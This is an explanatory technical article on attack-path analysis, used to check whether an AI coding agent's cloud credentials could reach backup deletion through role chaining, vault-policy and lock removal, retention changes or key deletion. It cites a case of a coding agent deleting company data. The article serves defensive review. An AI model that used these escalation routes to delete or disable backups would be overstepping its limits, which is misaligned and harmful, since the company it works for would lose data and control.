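# Checking whether an AI agent's credentials can reach backup deletion

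## Cloud permissions, backups and the question being asked

Attack-path analysis works out everything that one identity in a computer system could come to control, including what it could reach only by first taking on other identities. Security researchers developed it for corporate Windows networks and later applied it to the large cloud providers Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Companies now let AI agents work in those clouds, and agents need credentials just as employees do. Before an agent starts work, a company can use attack-path analysis to check what the agent's credentials could let it control.

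Suppose a company has two AWS accounts, which are containers for cloud resources and identities, each with its own administrators. The production account runs the company's service. The backup account holds copies of its databases and is kept separate to protect them from problems in production. A coding agent is about to start work in production under a role that can read logs, change application code and start deployments. None of the role's permissions mention backups, but someone still has to determine whether the agent could delete them before it starts work. One reason to check first is that a coding agent deleted data at the software company PocketOS.

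Checking the agent's own permissions for a delete action takes minutes but is not enough, because cloud platforms let identities take on other identities, and many ordinary jobs depend on this. The reviewer also has to check the permissions of every identity the agent could take on.

### Principals, roles and trust

A principal is an identity, such as a user, a role or a service identity, that can make requests to a cloud. Maria, an engineer who signs in with a password, is a principal, and so is the identity the coding agent uses to send its requests.

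A role is an identity with its own permissions that other principals can take on for a limited time. Taking on a role is called role assumption. According to *IAM roles*, part of AWS's identity and access management documentation, a role, unlike a user, belongs to no one person and has no password or long-term key. Maria might assume a role called LogReader to investigate a fault. AWS then issues her temporary credentials, which expire after twelve hours at most. While she uses them, she has LogReader's permissions instead of her own.

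Each role has a trust policy, which sets out who may assume it. AWS's *How to use trust policies with IAM roles* shows one that admits a single role, LiJuan, from one other account. Another example in the same post names the whole account, with an identifier that ends in "root". This covers any principal in the account that has permission to assume the role, although "root" can be misread as the account's root user, its all-powerful owner. AWS warns that naming the whole account may admit more principals than the administrator intended. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) points out that these can include principals created after the policy was written.

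A trust policy can also admit identities from outside the cloud. This kind of federated link lets an employee who signs in through Okta, or an automated job on the code-hosting site GitHub, assume a cloud role without holding a cloud password or key. The outside system issues a signed token, and AWS exchanges it for temporary credentials if the token meets the conditions in the trust policy. GitHub gives an example condition that admits only jobs from one branch of one repository. Even with such a condition, an agent that can push code to the branch may be able to run code under the cloud role, and a reviewer would not see this in the agent's AWS permissions.

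Azure and Google Cloud have similar access controls under different names, but the word "role" is easy to misread because both use it for a set of permissions rather than an identity. Microsoft's *What is Azure role-based access control (Azure RBAC)?* describes a grant of access as a combination of a principal, a role and a scope, where the scope is the set of resources the grant applies to.

A Google Cloud service account corresponds to an AWS role, and Google Cloud compares impersonating a service account to assuming a role in AWS. Azure has no equally close match. Microsoft pairs AWS roles for applications with managed identities, which an administrator assigns to a resource such as a virtual machine. A person can use a managed identity by running code on that resource. In an example from Microsoft's *Managed identity best practice recommendations*, Alice has no direct access to a storage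 account, but she is allowed to run code in a workflow whose managed identity has access. She can therefore read and write the stored data.

Federated links exist on all three platforms. Google Cloud accepts workloads running on AWS, Azure or in GitHub pipelines. InfoQ, a software news site, describes Microsoft's Entra Workload ID as the same idea for Azure.

| Term | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
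|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | User, role, service principal | User, group, service principal, managed identity | User, service account |
| Role (an identity that others take on) | IAM role | Managed identity, as the nearest match | Service account |
| Role assumption | AssumeRole request | Running code on a resource that has the managed identity | Service account impersonation |
| Control over who may do it | Trust policy and the caller's own permissions | Permission to run code on the resource, or to assign the identity elsewhere | Permission to obtain tokens for the service account |
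| Federated link | Outside identity provider in a trust policy | Entra Workload ID | Workload Identity Federation |

### Effective permissions

Several policies usually apply to a single request. A principal's effective permissions are what it can do when all the policies that allow, deny or limit its access are combined.

AWS lists nine types of policy. Two of them grant most permissions: identity-based policies, which administrators attach to a user or role, and resource-based policies, which they attach to a resource such as a storage bucket and which name the principals that may use it. Four other types limit permissions but don't grant any. A service control policy limits the principals in an account, and a resource control policy limits what anyone can do to the account's resources. A permissions boundary limits one user or role, and a session policy limits one set of temporary credentials.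 Even when these limits allow backup deletion, another policy must still grant it.

Any of these policies can also contain an explicit deny, which overrides any allow. According to AWS (2025), requests are refused by default, except those of the root user. The enforcement code first checks all the applicable policies for a matching deny and refuses the request if it finds one. Otherwise, it checks that each ceiling includes the action and that some policy grants it.

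For a role acting on a resource that has no policy of its own, this comes down to a short formula:

effective permissions = (identity-based grants ∩ service control policy ∩ resource control policy ∩ permissions boundary ∩ session policy) − explicit denies

The symbol ∩ means that an action must appear in every set. A ceiling that nobody has configured counts as allowing everything. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes the first three terms as an intersection.

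If a resource-based policy grants access directly to a particular role session in the same account, a permissions boundary that omits the action does not block the request, though an explicit deny still does. An administrator who relies on a boundary to keep an identity away from a resource therefore also has to read that resource's policy.

Azure adds together a principal's role assignments, but it first checks for deny assignments, which block access even if a role grants it. An Azure role can also exclude specific actions, but the exclusion applies only to that role, so a second assignment can still grant that action. Google Cloud has allow policies, deny policies and principal access boundaries, which limit the resources a principal is eligible to access. According to Google Cloud, a refusal under any of the three prevents access.

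### Consent on both sides

When a principal in one AWS account requests access to a resource in another, AWS evaluates the request in both accounts and allows it only if both evaluations allow it. AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* gives the example of Carlos, a developer whose role has a policy in his own account granting full access to the objects in another account's bucket. The bucket's policy lets the role create and edit objects but not delete them, so Carlos can't delete a file there even though his own account allows it. When he tries to save a file to a different bucket, which holds logs, a deny in his own role's policy blocks the request.

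Role assumption across accounts follows the same rule. A production role can assume a role in the backup account only if the backup role's trust policy allows it and the production role has permission to make the request.

How much protection this gives depends on who controls each side. A trust policy that names the whole production account delegates authority to that account, in AWS's words, and production's administrators then choose which of their principals may assume the role. Anyone who can edit permissions in production can therefore grant the second consent. If the agent can edit those permissions, or can act as another principal that can, the second consent protects very little.

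The rule is looser within a single account, where a principal named directly in a role's trust policy needs no permission of its own to assume that role. A reviewer who read only the agent's policies would miss that the agent can assume the role.

### Three principals and a graph

Role A is the agent's role in the production account. Role B is a deployment role in the same account. Role C is a maintenance role in the backup account and can delete recovery points, which are stored backups from which the company can restore data.

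A's policies let the agent read logs, change code and assume B, which it needs to do to start deployments. B can assume C because the deployment job takes a fresh backup before each release. C's trust policy admits only B. The agent can assume B, use B's temporary credentials to assume C, and delete the recovery points. No single document shows this path, because A's policies don't mention backups and C's trust policy doesn't mention A.

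AWS calls this role chaining and limits the resulting session to one hour, which is long enough to send a deletion request. Denying backup deletion in A's own policies would not help either, because A's permissions and restrictions stop applying once the agent assumes B. A similar deny in a service control policy on the production account also fails, because such a policy covers that account's principals and C belongs to the backup account. To close the path, an administrator has to remove one of the links (for instance, by taking B out of C's trust policy) or place the deny where it applies to C.

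Google documents the same kind of chain as a normal feature. Google Cloud's *Create short-lived credentials for multiple service accounts* describes how one service account can obtain a credential for a third through a second, if each account has the necessary grant on the next. The credential represents only the last account in the chain.

A reviewer can trace three roles by hand, but a large company may have hundreds of accounts, each with its own roles, and searching them all requires a more systematic method. A permission graph is a map with principals and resources as points and the possible steps between them as arrows. An attack path is a chain of steps, each allowed by the configuration, from one principal to another principal or to a resource. The search starts with A and adds every principal that A can become, which in this case is B. It then repeats the step from B, which adds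 C. When a round adds no new principals, the search stops and the tool checks the effective permissions of every principal collected.

Role assumption accounts for only some of the arrows in the graph. Permission to create access keys for another user gives control of that user, and permission to edit a role's trust policy can let the holder of that permission assume the role. Other arrows depend on what exists in the account. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) gives the example of permission to change the code of a cloud function, a small program that the provider runs on demand. This permission yields no new access if the account has no functions, if none of them runs under a role, or if nothing runs the altered code. A graph drawn from policies alone would get such cases wrong.

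### Where the method came from

The approach became popular with Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing the users and computers of a corporate network. In 2016 Andy Robbins, Rohan Vazarkar and Will Schroeder released BloodHound, a free tool that collected group memberships, login sessions and administrative rights from a network and assembled them into a graph. A tester or defender could then look up the shortest chain from an ordinary user to a domain administrator. In 2018 Spencer Gietzen of Rhino Security Labs published a well-known list of 21 AWS permissions and combinations of permissions that a principal could use to raise its own privileges or gain access to another principal. The list has kept growing, and the catalogue that Datadog Security Labs released in December 2025 had 65 entries.

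PMapper (Principal Mapper), which Erik Steringer developed at the security consultancy NCC Group, applied the graph to AWS. *Principal Mapper (PMapper)*, a listing for the hacker conference DEF CON, explains that a query checks whether a principal may perform an action and then whether any principal it can reach may do so. For example, a user who cannot read a stored file may be able to start a virtual machine under a role that can. SpecterOps, the company behind BloodHound, announced the extension of its commercial edition to AWS much later, in July 2026.

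### The two ends of the search

Much of this work looked for paths to administrator access, but the question here is whether a credential can reach backup deletion. In the example, C can delete backups without being an administrator. A tool that searched only for routes to full control could therefore miss the path from A to C even if it worked correctly. The reviewer has to write down both the starting point of the search and its target.

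The start set is every credential the agent holds or could obtain from where it runs. It includes the agent's assigned role, any key left in a configuration file on the same machine, and any federated link the agent could use through a repository it can change.

The target set is every action that deletes backups, makes them unusable, shortens their retention or removes their protection, such as lifting a retention lock, a setting that blocks deletion until a set time. Deletion alone can require more than one entry in the set. AWS Backup, the provider's central backup service, keeps recovery points in containers called vaults, and a vault's access policy controls what users can do through that service. But AWS's *Access control* notes that some recovery points, including disk and database snapshots, are also accessible through the disk and database services' own interfaces. If the reviewer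 forgets those interfaces, the search can report no path from the start set to the target set even when the agent's credentials can delete backups through them.

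## Provider documentation: which actions destroy or weaken backups

If the reviewer enters "delete a recovery point" as the only target, an attack-path tool will pass an agent that can remove the backups' protection or destroy the key that decrypts them. The reviewer can start looking for other targets in the providers' lists of permissions. AWS lists more than a hundred for AWS Backup alone. Many of them only allow reading information, and the dangerous ones allow different kinds of damage.

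### Permissions within AWS Backup

DeleteRecoveryPoint deletes a backup. A principal can use it without permission to delete disk or database snapshots, because AWS Backup performs the deletion under its own role, as AWS's *Backup deletion* explains. A reviewer who looked only for principals with snapshot-deletion permissions would miss those that can delete backups only through DeleteRecoveryPoint.

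The UpdateRecoveryPointLifecycle permission lets its holder change how long AWS Backup keeps an existing recovery point. If someone shortens that period from a year to a week, AWS Backup later deletes the backup as a routine expiry. The permission doesn't work on continuous backups, which let a company restore a database to a chosen second within the past 35 days at most. For those, AWS requires a change to the backup plan, which sets what AWS Backup copies, how often, and how long it keeps the result. The new retention period can be as short as one day and applies once the next backup finishes. Someone with permission to edit a plan can therefore cause a company to lose backups it already has.

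Deleting a backup plan removes backups more slowly, because AWS Backup stops creating recovery points but still deletes the existing ones on schedule. AWS's *Stopping or deleting continuous backups* notes that the service keeps the retention period of a deleted rule. If nobody notices the deletion, a database with 35-day retention has no backups left after 35 days. DeleteBackupSelection has the same effect on the resources it drops from a plan, and UpdateRegionSettings can turn off coverage of a whole service in one region.

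Some backups can be stopped without any AWS Backup permission. Continuous backups of S3 buckets rely on event notifications. According to AWS's *Continuous backups and point-in-time recovery (PITR)*, these backups stop if someone turns off a bucket's notifications or disables the rule that AWS Backup uses to receive them. AWS Backup recreates a disabled rule the next time an active plan runs, so disabling the rule leaves a gap in the backup record.

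Other permissions leave backups in place but remove protections against deleting them later. A legal hold keeps recovery points past their normal expiry until someone releases it. According to AWS's *How do I delete recovery points that are under a legal hold*, a principal with CancelLegalHold can release the hold, and the recovery points can then be deleted as usual. DeleteBackupVaultLockConfiguration removes a vault's retention lock if the lock allows removal.

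The vault's access policy can also protect backups. An administrator can add a deny that blocks deletion for everyone except a few named principals, but a principal who can replace the policy can remove the deny. AWS's automated check for this, *backup-recovery-point-manual-deletion-disabled*, requires the deny to cover three actions: deleting a recovery point, changing its lifecycle and replacing the policy. It does not require the deny to cover DeleteBackupVaultAccessPolicy, a separate permission that deletes the policy. A vault can therefore pass even if a principal can still delete the policy, so the administrator should add that action to the deny.

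### Recovery points that other services can reach

A vault's access policy doesn't apply to other services' interfaces, so AWS's *Vault access policies* suggests controlling those interfaces with separate policies. The relevant interfaces depend on the type of recovery point. In AWS's list of identifiers, disk snapshots and machine images belong to the virtual machine service EC2, database snapshots belong to the database service RDS, and some backups belong to DynamoDB, FSx or Redshift. Backups of S3 buckets and EFS file systems belong to AWS Backup itself. For each type that belongs to another service, the reviewer has to find out whether that service would delete the recovery point.

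AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS snapshot* states that users can't delete a snapshot through EC2 if AWS Backup manages it (EBS is the disk service whose snapshots EC2 handles). AWS applies the same rule to machine images that AWS Backup created. EC2's snapshot-deletion permission therefore can't be used to delete these recovery points, but it belongs in the target set if the company also takes its own snapshots. The backup account needs a copy of those snapshots, not just shared access, because every account loses access to a shared snapshot when the owner deletes it.

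A principal can still use EC2 to block or delay a restore. Disabling a machine image blocks restores from it until someone enables it again, and AWS notes that this works even on backups under a vault lock or legal hold. Moving a disk snapshot to archive storage makes restoring it take longer. AWS recommends denying the archiving permission to everyone except the roles that backup plans use.

In RDS, which actions can destroy or weaken a backup depends on the kind of backup. Once AWS Backup manages a database's continuous backups, nobody can change their retention through RDS, according to AWS's *Amazon Relational Database Service backups*. RDS also blocks attempts to delete such a database together with its automated backups. Broadcom's support page *Deleting RDS DB Instance fails with "NoDeleteAutomatedBackups must be specified"* shows the error.

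The documentation is less clear about the periodic snapshots that AWS Backup takes. RDS classes them as manual snapshots, which users can normally delete through RDS. AWS's *Deleting a DB snapshot for Amazon RDS* directs readers to the AWS Backup console for backups that AWS Backup manages, but it doesn't state that RDS would reject a direct deletion request. Until someone has tested such a request on a disposable snapshot in a test account, the reviewer should keep RDS's snapshot-deletion permission in the target set. The identifiers of these snapshots begin with "awsbackup:", so an administrator can also deny deletion of just these snapshots in the policies of production roles.

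RDS also makes its own automated backups, which vault policies and vault locks don't cover. Setting their retention period to zero deletes them. This requires the ModifyDBInstance permission, whose name doesn't suggest backups. Deployment roles often hold it because it also allows ordinary changes such as resizing a database.

A principal with both DisassociateRecoveryPoint and ModifyDBInstance could delete a continuous RDS backup that AWS Backup manages. DisassociateRecoveryPoint ends AWS Backup's management of the backup and returns control to RDS with the data intact. The principal could then use ModifyDBInstance to set the retention to zero. Neither permission deletes the managed backup by itself, so the reviewer has to enter the pair as a target.

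### The account boundary

The only vault request AWS Backup accepts from another account is to copy a backup into the vault. It rejects any other cross-account request, whatever the vault's access policy allows. In the example, role A and role B in production therefore cannot directly delete a recovery point in the backup account. They would have to go through a principal in that account, such as role C. This makes the search easier, because the reviewer can list the principals in the backup account that can delete recovery points and work backwards through the trust policies that let others assume those roles.

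EC2 and RDS also let only the owning account delete a snapshot. Logically air-gapped vaults, a more isolated type, can be shared with other accounts for restores, but their access policies are subject to the same restriction. In S3, however, a bucket's policy can let a principal in another account delete objects, so if the company keeps database exports in a bucket, production credentials may be able to delete them directly.

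The account boundary protects only the backups copied across it. AWS Backup can't copy an RDS continuous backup to another account, so it copies a snapshot instead. The company in the example may have thirty days of continuous history in production but only one snapshot a day in the backup account. Even if no path leads to C, an agent that reached the production backups could destroy the company's ability to restore to a particular second.

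### What a lock does to the graph

AWS Backup Vault Lock blocks deletion and lifecycle changes for every recovery point in a vault. Its two modes change the permission graph differently.

In governance mode, a principal with DeleteBackupVaultLockConfiguration can remove the lock at any time. The lock adds a step to the path. If R is the set of all principals the agent can act as, including its own role, then:

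deletion is possible ⇔ some principal in R can remove the lock, and some principal in R can delete recovery points

The two permissions can belong to different principals, because the agent can use one set of credentials after the other. Giving them to separate roles therefore doesn't protect the backups if the agent can assume both roles. A tool that looks for a single principal with both permissions would miss this path.

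In compliance mode, the lock becomes permanent after a grace time. After that, no one, including the account's root user and AWS itself, can delete a recovery point through AWS Backup before its retention period ends. No set of permissions in R changes that. The reviewer can therefore remove early deletion through AWS Backup from the target set, and no longer needs the tool to find every path to it.

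The grace time must be at least three days and can be as long as 36,500 days, about a hundred years. During that time, a principal with the right permission can still remove the lock, so the vault should be grouped with vaults in governance mode. AWS reports a vault as "Locked: true" as soon as any lock is in place, even during the grace time, so the reviewer also has to check the "LockDate" field, which shows when the lock becomes permanent. A governance lock has no such date. Administrators who set locks by script can create a governance lock by accident, because AWS creates one whenever the request omits the length of the grace time.

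Even a permanent vault lock guarantees only the retention that each recovery point already has, so a backup with a one-day retention period still expires after one day. An administrator can set a minimum retention period on the vault, but it doesn't apply to recovery points already stored there. AWS Backup enforces the minimum on new ones by making the backup job fail, so a principal who shortens the retention in a backup plan below the minimum stops new backups. Someone who can lock an unlocked vault could also make every scheduled job fail by setting a very low maximum retention period. PutBackupVaultLockConfiguration therefore belongs in the target set, although its usual purpose is protection. AWS lets administrators restrict the values that a principal may use in such a request.

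S3 Object Lock makes the same distinction but applies it to each version of an object. In governance mode, a principal with BypassGovernanceRetention and permission to delete versions can delete a protected version early, so the target is that pair of permissions. Unlike with Vault Lock, nobody has to remove the lock first. In compliance mode, no user, including root, can delete the version or shorten its retention period, so the graph omits early deletion, as it does for a vault. An object can also have a legal hold, which a principal with PutObjectLegalHold can lift. An ordinary delete request on a locked object succeeds, but it only adds a delete marker and leaves the protected version in place. For buckets without Object Lock, the target set should include permission to edit lifecycle rules, since a rule can expire old versions without a delete request.

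Closing an AWS account eventually deletes its backups, even those in a vault with a compliance lock. AWS suspends the closed account for 90 days with its backups intact, then deletes the vault's contents. The graph therefore needs to include every principal that can close the backup account, including the cloud organization's management account and the root user.

### Encryption keys

An encrypted backup is useless without its key, and none of these locks protects the key. AWS's *Considerations for Amazon EBS snapshot lock*, which covers a separate lock for individual disk snapshots, states that a user can delete the key that encrypts a locked snapshot. Vault Lock doesn't protect keys either. An agent that could delete the key but had no access to the vault could still make the recovery points impossible to restore.

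In AWS's key service, a principal with ScheduleKeyDeletion can start a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, after which the loss of the key is permanent. The key can't decrypt anything during that period, but an administrator can still cancel the deletion. DisableKey takes effect immediately, and an administrator can reverse it. AWS lists a missing or disabled key among the reasons that a copy to another account fails, so disabling a key in production can also stop new backups from reaching the backup account. Permission to rewrite the key's policy belongs in the target set too, because a principal could use it to grant itself the other two permissions or to block the role that performs restores.

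The reviewer has to establish which key protects which copy. A recovery point of an encrypted disk normally uses the same key as the disk, and that key is likely to be in the production account. Customers can't delete keys that AWS manages, but AWS Backup doesn't support cross-account copies of disks or RDS databases with those keys, because it doesn't fully manage those resource types. To copy them, the company needs its own key, which someone in the company will be able to delete. It is safer to encrypt the copy in the backup account with a second key held in that account. The key service doesn't accept deletion requests from other accounts, so A and B would again have to go through a principal in the backup account.

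### Azure and Google Cloud

Azure keeps many backups in Recovery Services vaults. Soft delete, one of the vaults' two protections, keeps deleted backup data for 14 days by default and up to 180, during which an administrator can restore it. If soft delete is set to always-on, nobody can turn it off. Otherwise, permission to change the setting belongs in the target set, because a principal could turn soft delete off before deleting backups.

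An immutable Azure vault blocks the deletion of backup data before its retention period ends, and blocks policy changes that would shorten retention. An administrator can reverse immutability until someone locks it, after which nobody can. Unlocked immutability therefore adds a step to the path, as governance mode does in AWS, while locked immutability removes the deletion target. Neither prevents a principal from stopping future backups while keeping the old ones. Immutability also doesn't cover operational backups, such as disk snapshots that remain in the company's own subscription, so the target set must include the ordinary permission to delete snapshots.

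Azure can also require a principal to have permission on both the vault and a Resource Guard, a second resource that a different administrator controls, to perform sensitive vault operations. This helps only if the agent can't reach a principal with access to the guard.

In Google Cloud, the Backup and DR service stores backups in backup vaults, each with a minimum retention period of at least one day. Nobody can delete a backup before that period ends. An administrator can lock the minimum so that nobody can reduce it later. Without the lock, a principal who can update the vault can reduce the minimum, so that action is a target. The vault's storage is outside the company's projects, so permissions on ordinary disks and snapshots don't apply to it. Snapshots that a team takes directly in Compute Engine, the virtual machine service, have no such protection, and a principal with permission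 to delete snapshots in the project can delete them.

If the company manages its own encryption keys, they need the same attention on both platforms. Azure Key Vault's purge protection setting prevents permanent deletion during a recovery period, but a principal can still disable the key and block restores. Google Cloud waits 30 days by default before it destroys a key version, and an administrator can cancel the destruction in that time.

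### The target set

The table gives a starting list for all three providers. A company should add the deletion permissions of any other service that holds its backups.

| Action | Effect | Does a lock stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| **AWS** | | |
| Delete a recovery point | The backup is gone | Yes, but in governance mode or during the grace time a principal can remove the lock first |
| Shorten a recovery point's lifecycle | The backup expires early | Same as for deletion |
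| Remove the vault lock | Recovery points become deletable | Only a compliance lock after its grace time |
| Put a lock with a very low maximum retention on a vault | New backup jobs fail | Only if a permanent lock is already in place |
| Change or delete the vault's access policy | Denies against deletion disappear | Don't rely on it, though a permanent lock still blocks early deletion |
| Cancel a legal hold | Recovery points return to their normal retention | No, but a vault lock still enforces that retention |
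| Delete or edit a backup plan or its selections | New backups stop or expire sooner | No |
| Disassociate a continuous RDS backup, then set its retention to zero in RDS | The continuous backup is gone | Unclear: AWS's description of Vault Lock names deletion and lifecycle changes, not disassociation |
| Set the retention of RDS's own automated backups to zero | Those backups are gone | No |
| Disable a machine image | Restores from it fail until someone enables it | No |
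| Delete a version of an S3 object | That copy is gone | Object Lock does, except against a bypass permission in governance mode |
| Close the account that holds the vault | AWS deletes the backups after 90 days | No |
| **Azure** | | |
| Delete backup data or shorten its retention | Backups are gone or expire early | Immutability does, and nobody can reverse it once locked |
| Turn off soft delete | Deleted backups can't be recovered | Always-on soft delete does |
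| Stop protection but keep existing data | New backups stop | No |
| **Google Cloud** | | |
| Delete a backup from a backup vault | The backup is gone | Yes, until the enforced minimum retention has passed |
| Lower the vault's minimum retention | Backups can be deleted sooner | Only if an administrator has locked the minimum |
| Delete a Compute Engine snapshot | The snapshot is gone | No, because a backup vault's retention doesn't cover it |
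| **All three** | | |
| Disable or delete a customer-managed encryption key | Nobody can restore the backups that depend on it | No, though waiting periods and purge protection can delay or prevent permanent loss |

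## Theory: what a search of permissions can prove

After writing down a start set and a target set, the reviewer asks whether any sequence of permitted steps leads from the first to the second. Computer scientists have studied this question since the 1970s, at first for computers shared by many users. No method can answer it for every possible system, but a computer can answer it quickly for some kinds. Developers of attack-path tools try to describe the cloud as a system of one of these kinds, so a finding that no path exists is only as reliable as that description.

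### The safety question

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a system's permissions as a table with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Commands change the table. A command first checks whether certain cells contain certain rights, and if they do, it adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. The owner of a file might use a command to let another user read the file.

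The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right into a cell that lacked it. Here, the right is permission to delete recovery points, and the cell is in the agent's row.

Harrison and colleagues advised removing trusted subjects from the table before checking whether a system is safe. Without this step, almost every system would count as unsafe, because an owner can always give a right away. The administrators of the backup account could likewise rewrite role C's trust policy to admit the agent, but the reviewer is checking what the agent can do, so the search should include only steps that the agent can take or cause. A deployment job that runs whatever code the agent pushes has to stay in the search, because the agent controls what the job does.

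The paper's main result is that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. The proof uses a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed how to build a permission system that imitates any Turing machine. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, each symbol becomes a right that the subject has over itself, and each move of the machine becomes a command. When the machine moves past the part of the tape it has used, the command creates a new subject. One particular right appears in the table only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that always answered the safety question could therefore also tell whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm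 can do.

Real systems can hold only a limited number of users and files, so the question can be answered in principle, but the answer may take too long to compute. Harrison and colleagues showed that even for systems that can't create anything new, the problem belongs to a class of problems whose running time probably grows exponentially with the size of the system.

Someone can prove that a system is unsafe by listing the commands that leak an access right, and anyone can check the list. There is probably no guarantee that a short proof of safety exists, even in a restricted class of systems where each command makes a single change. Similarly, a reviewer using an attack-path tool can check a reported path link by link, but has nothing to check if the tool reports "no paths found".

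### A system with a quick answer

The impossibility result applies to a method that must work for every set of commands. Later in 1976, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, showed that the question can be easy for one fixed set. Their system became known as the take-grant model. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, sets out its four rules for a graph in which arrows stand for rights:

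- **Take:** a subject with the take right over something can copy that thing's rights for itself.
- **Grant:** a subject with the grant right over something can give it copies of its own rights.
- **Create:** a subject can create something new and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up its own rights.

Suppose Maria has the grant right over Tom, and Tom can read a payroll file. Maria can pass rights to Tom, but no rule lets her take any from him directly. However, she can create a new object, keep the take and grant rights over it, and give Tom the grant right over it. Tom then grants the object his right to read the file, and Maria takes that right from the object.

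Among subjects that cooperate, rights can therefore travel along an arrow in either direction. An algorithm only has to find which subjects are connected, without trying different orders of steps. Some extra conditions apply where a connection runs through objects, which can't act. The algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

The calculation assumes that every subject helps. Snyder also worked out when someone can obtain a right even though its owner refuses to grant it. The owner may still take part in other steps, because someone could trick them into helping. This fits AI agents well, because nobody at the company has to decide to help the agent reach the backups. If the agent can change a script that Maria runs every morning, the search treats Maria as cooperating.

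### How permissions flow in AWS

AWS has more than 14,000 operations instead of four rules. Hu and Khurshid (*TAC*, 2023; current version 2026) found that the operations that matter for escalation share a pattern of passing permissions from one entity to another. An entity can be a user, a group, a role or a service, such as a virtual machine.

A permission flow from one entity to another means that the second can receive the first one's permissions. The flow is enabled if the second entity receives them now, and disabled if someone would first have to make a change, such as assuming a role. The arrows go from a role to the principal that gains its permissions, the opposite direction from those in the permission graph described earlier.

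Hu and Khurshid's permission flow graph has four parts: the entities E, the flows F, a record A of the permissions each entity has, and a record W of which flows are enabled. One rule updates A:

A′(e₂) = A(e₂) ∪ ⋃ { A(e₁) : (e₁, e₂) ∈ F and W(e₁, e₂) = true }

The symbol ∪ joins two sets, and ⋃ joins all the sets that meet the condition after the colon. Each entity e₂ keeps its own permissions and receives those of every entity with an enabled flow to it. The tool applies the rule repeatedly until nothing changes, which is called reaching a fixed point.

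The fixed point shows which permissions each entity has before anyone makes a change. The tool then checks whether the entity the reviewer is worried about, such as the agent's role, has any permission that could enable a disabled flow. If so, the tool enables that flow and applies the rule again. It reports an attack path if the entity receives the target permission.

Hu and Khurshid illustrate this with the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, which exposed the records of more than 100 million customers. An intruder controlled a virtual machine whose role could assume another role with access to stored files. Without the users and the group in their diagram, the starting point is:

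A(machine) = { }

A(machine's role) = { assume the storage role }

A(storage role) = { read files }

Only the flow from the machine's role to the machine is enabled. Applying the rule once gives the machine permission to assume the storage role, and applying it again changes nothing. But the machine now has a permission that can enable the flow from the storage role. With that flow enabled, the rule gives:

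A(machine) = { assume the storage role, read files }

The target was permission to read files, so the tool reports a path. If the second role had been able to delete recovery points, the same calculation would have shown that the machine could delete them too.

Hu and Khurshid sort the ways of gaining permissions into five categories. For each category, they write templates, which list the operations that can enable a flow between two types of entity.

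| Category | What happens | Example | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission request | An entity asks AWS to grant more permissions | A user attaches a more powerful policy to itself | 15 |
| Permission delegation | One entity serves as a go-between to get permissions for another | An update through CloudFormation, AWS's deployment service, changes the role of a cloud function | 149 |
| Permission inheritance | An entity forms a link to another that already has the permissions | A user joins a group | 6 |
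| Code execution | An entity runs code with another's permissions | A user changes the code of a cloud function | 42 |
| Credential takeover | An entity creates or resets another's credentials | A user creates an access key for a colleague | 7 |

A template has three parts: the type of entity that permissions come from, the type that receives them, and the operations that can connect the two. The template for groups and users, for instance, contains the operation that adds a user to a group. To find the templates, Hu and Khurshid manually checked AWS's documentation for every operation to see whether the operation could enable a flow. They then combined operations that connect the same two types of entity into one template, which left 219 templates.

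About two thirds of the templates concern delegation. These operations are easy for a reviewer to overlook because they often belong to deployment or automation services and their names don't mention access control. Companies also have good reason to grant them to a coding agent, which needs them to start deployments.

### When a step takes something away

The search ends partly because the rule for permission flows only adds permissions. Each round must add at least one new pair of an entity and a permission or the search stops, and the number of possible pairs is finite. The largest real configuration that Hu and Khurshid examined had 251 entities and 2,826 permissions, which allows about 709,000 pairs. In practice, the analysis finished within 40 seconds.

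Even when permissions only accumulate, a search also needs a finite list of entities and permissions. The lecture slides *Decidability* (2014) list the result that no general algorithm can answer the safety question, even for systems that never delete or destroy anything. Such systems can still create new subjects without limit.

If the agent keeps every permission it gains, combinations of permissions are easy to check. For the pair in the previous section that together could destroy a continuous database backup, the reviewer only has to see whether the principals the agent can reach have both permissions between them.

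The assumption that permissions only accumulate is harder to justify for backups. In Harrison and colleagues' model, a command can test whether a right is present but not whether one is absent, so deleting a right never makes another command possible. In AWS, by contrast, a request to delete a recovery point succeeds only if no deny or lock applies, so removing a deny or a lock can make the deletion possible. It is easy to assume accumulation by mistake. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found that a proof in the 1976 paper wrongly relied on it, and supplied a corrected one.

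Shevrin and Margalit (2023), in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, give an example of an attack that includes removing a deny. An administrator role can create and edit any role whose name starts with "dept2/", except itself. A storage bucket's policy lets only roles whose names start with "dept1/" read the files, and denies everyone else. Someone with the administrator role's credentials creates a new role, gives it wide permissions and assumes it. The new role can't read the files because of the deny, but it can delete the bucket's policy. This removes the deny, and the role's own permissions then let it read the files. The company could prevent this by putting the deny in a service control policy that nobody in the account can edit.

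The same thing can happen with a backup vault. Suppose a vault's access policy denies everyone deletion of recovery points, but role C has permission to delete both recovery points and the policy. A tool that works out effective permissions only once, at the start, finds that C can't delete backups and reports no problem, even though C can delete the policy and then the backups. A tool that ignored all denies would find this path, but it would also report many principals that a deny does stop.

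A better method is to represent the removal of a deny as a fact the search can add, such as "the deny on this vault is gone". The fact starts out false, becomes true when the search reaches a principal that can delete the policy, and then stays true. The search now accumulates facts as well as permissions, and it still ends. The rule for governance-mode locks in the previous section works this way.

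This method can produce false alarms because a step may remove a permission the agent needs later. Shevrin and Margalit point out that a principal could attach a policy that contains both an allow and a deny, gaining one permission but losing another. An accumulating search keeps both permissions and may report a path that would fail. The reviewer loses some time checking that path, but the method doesn't miss real paths.

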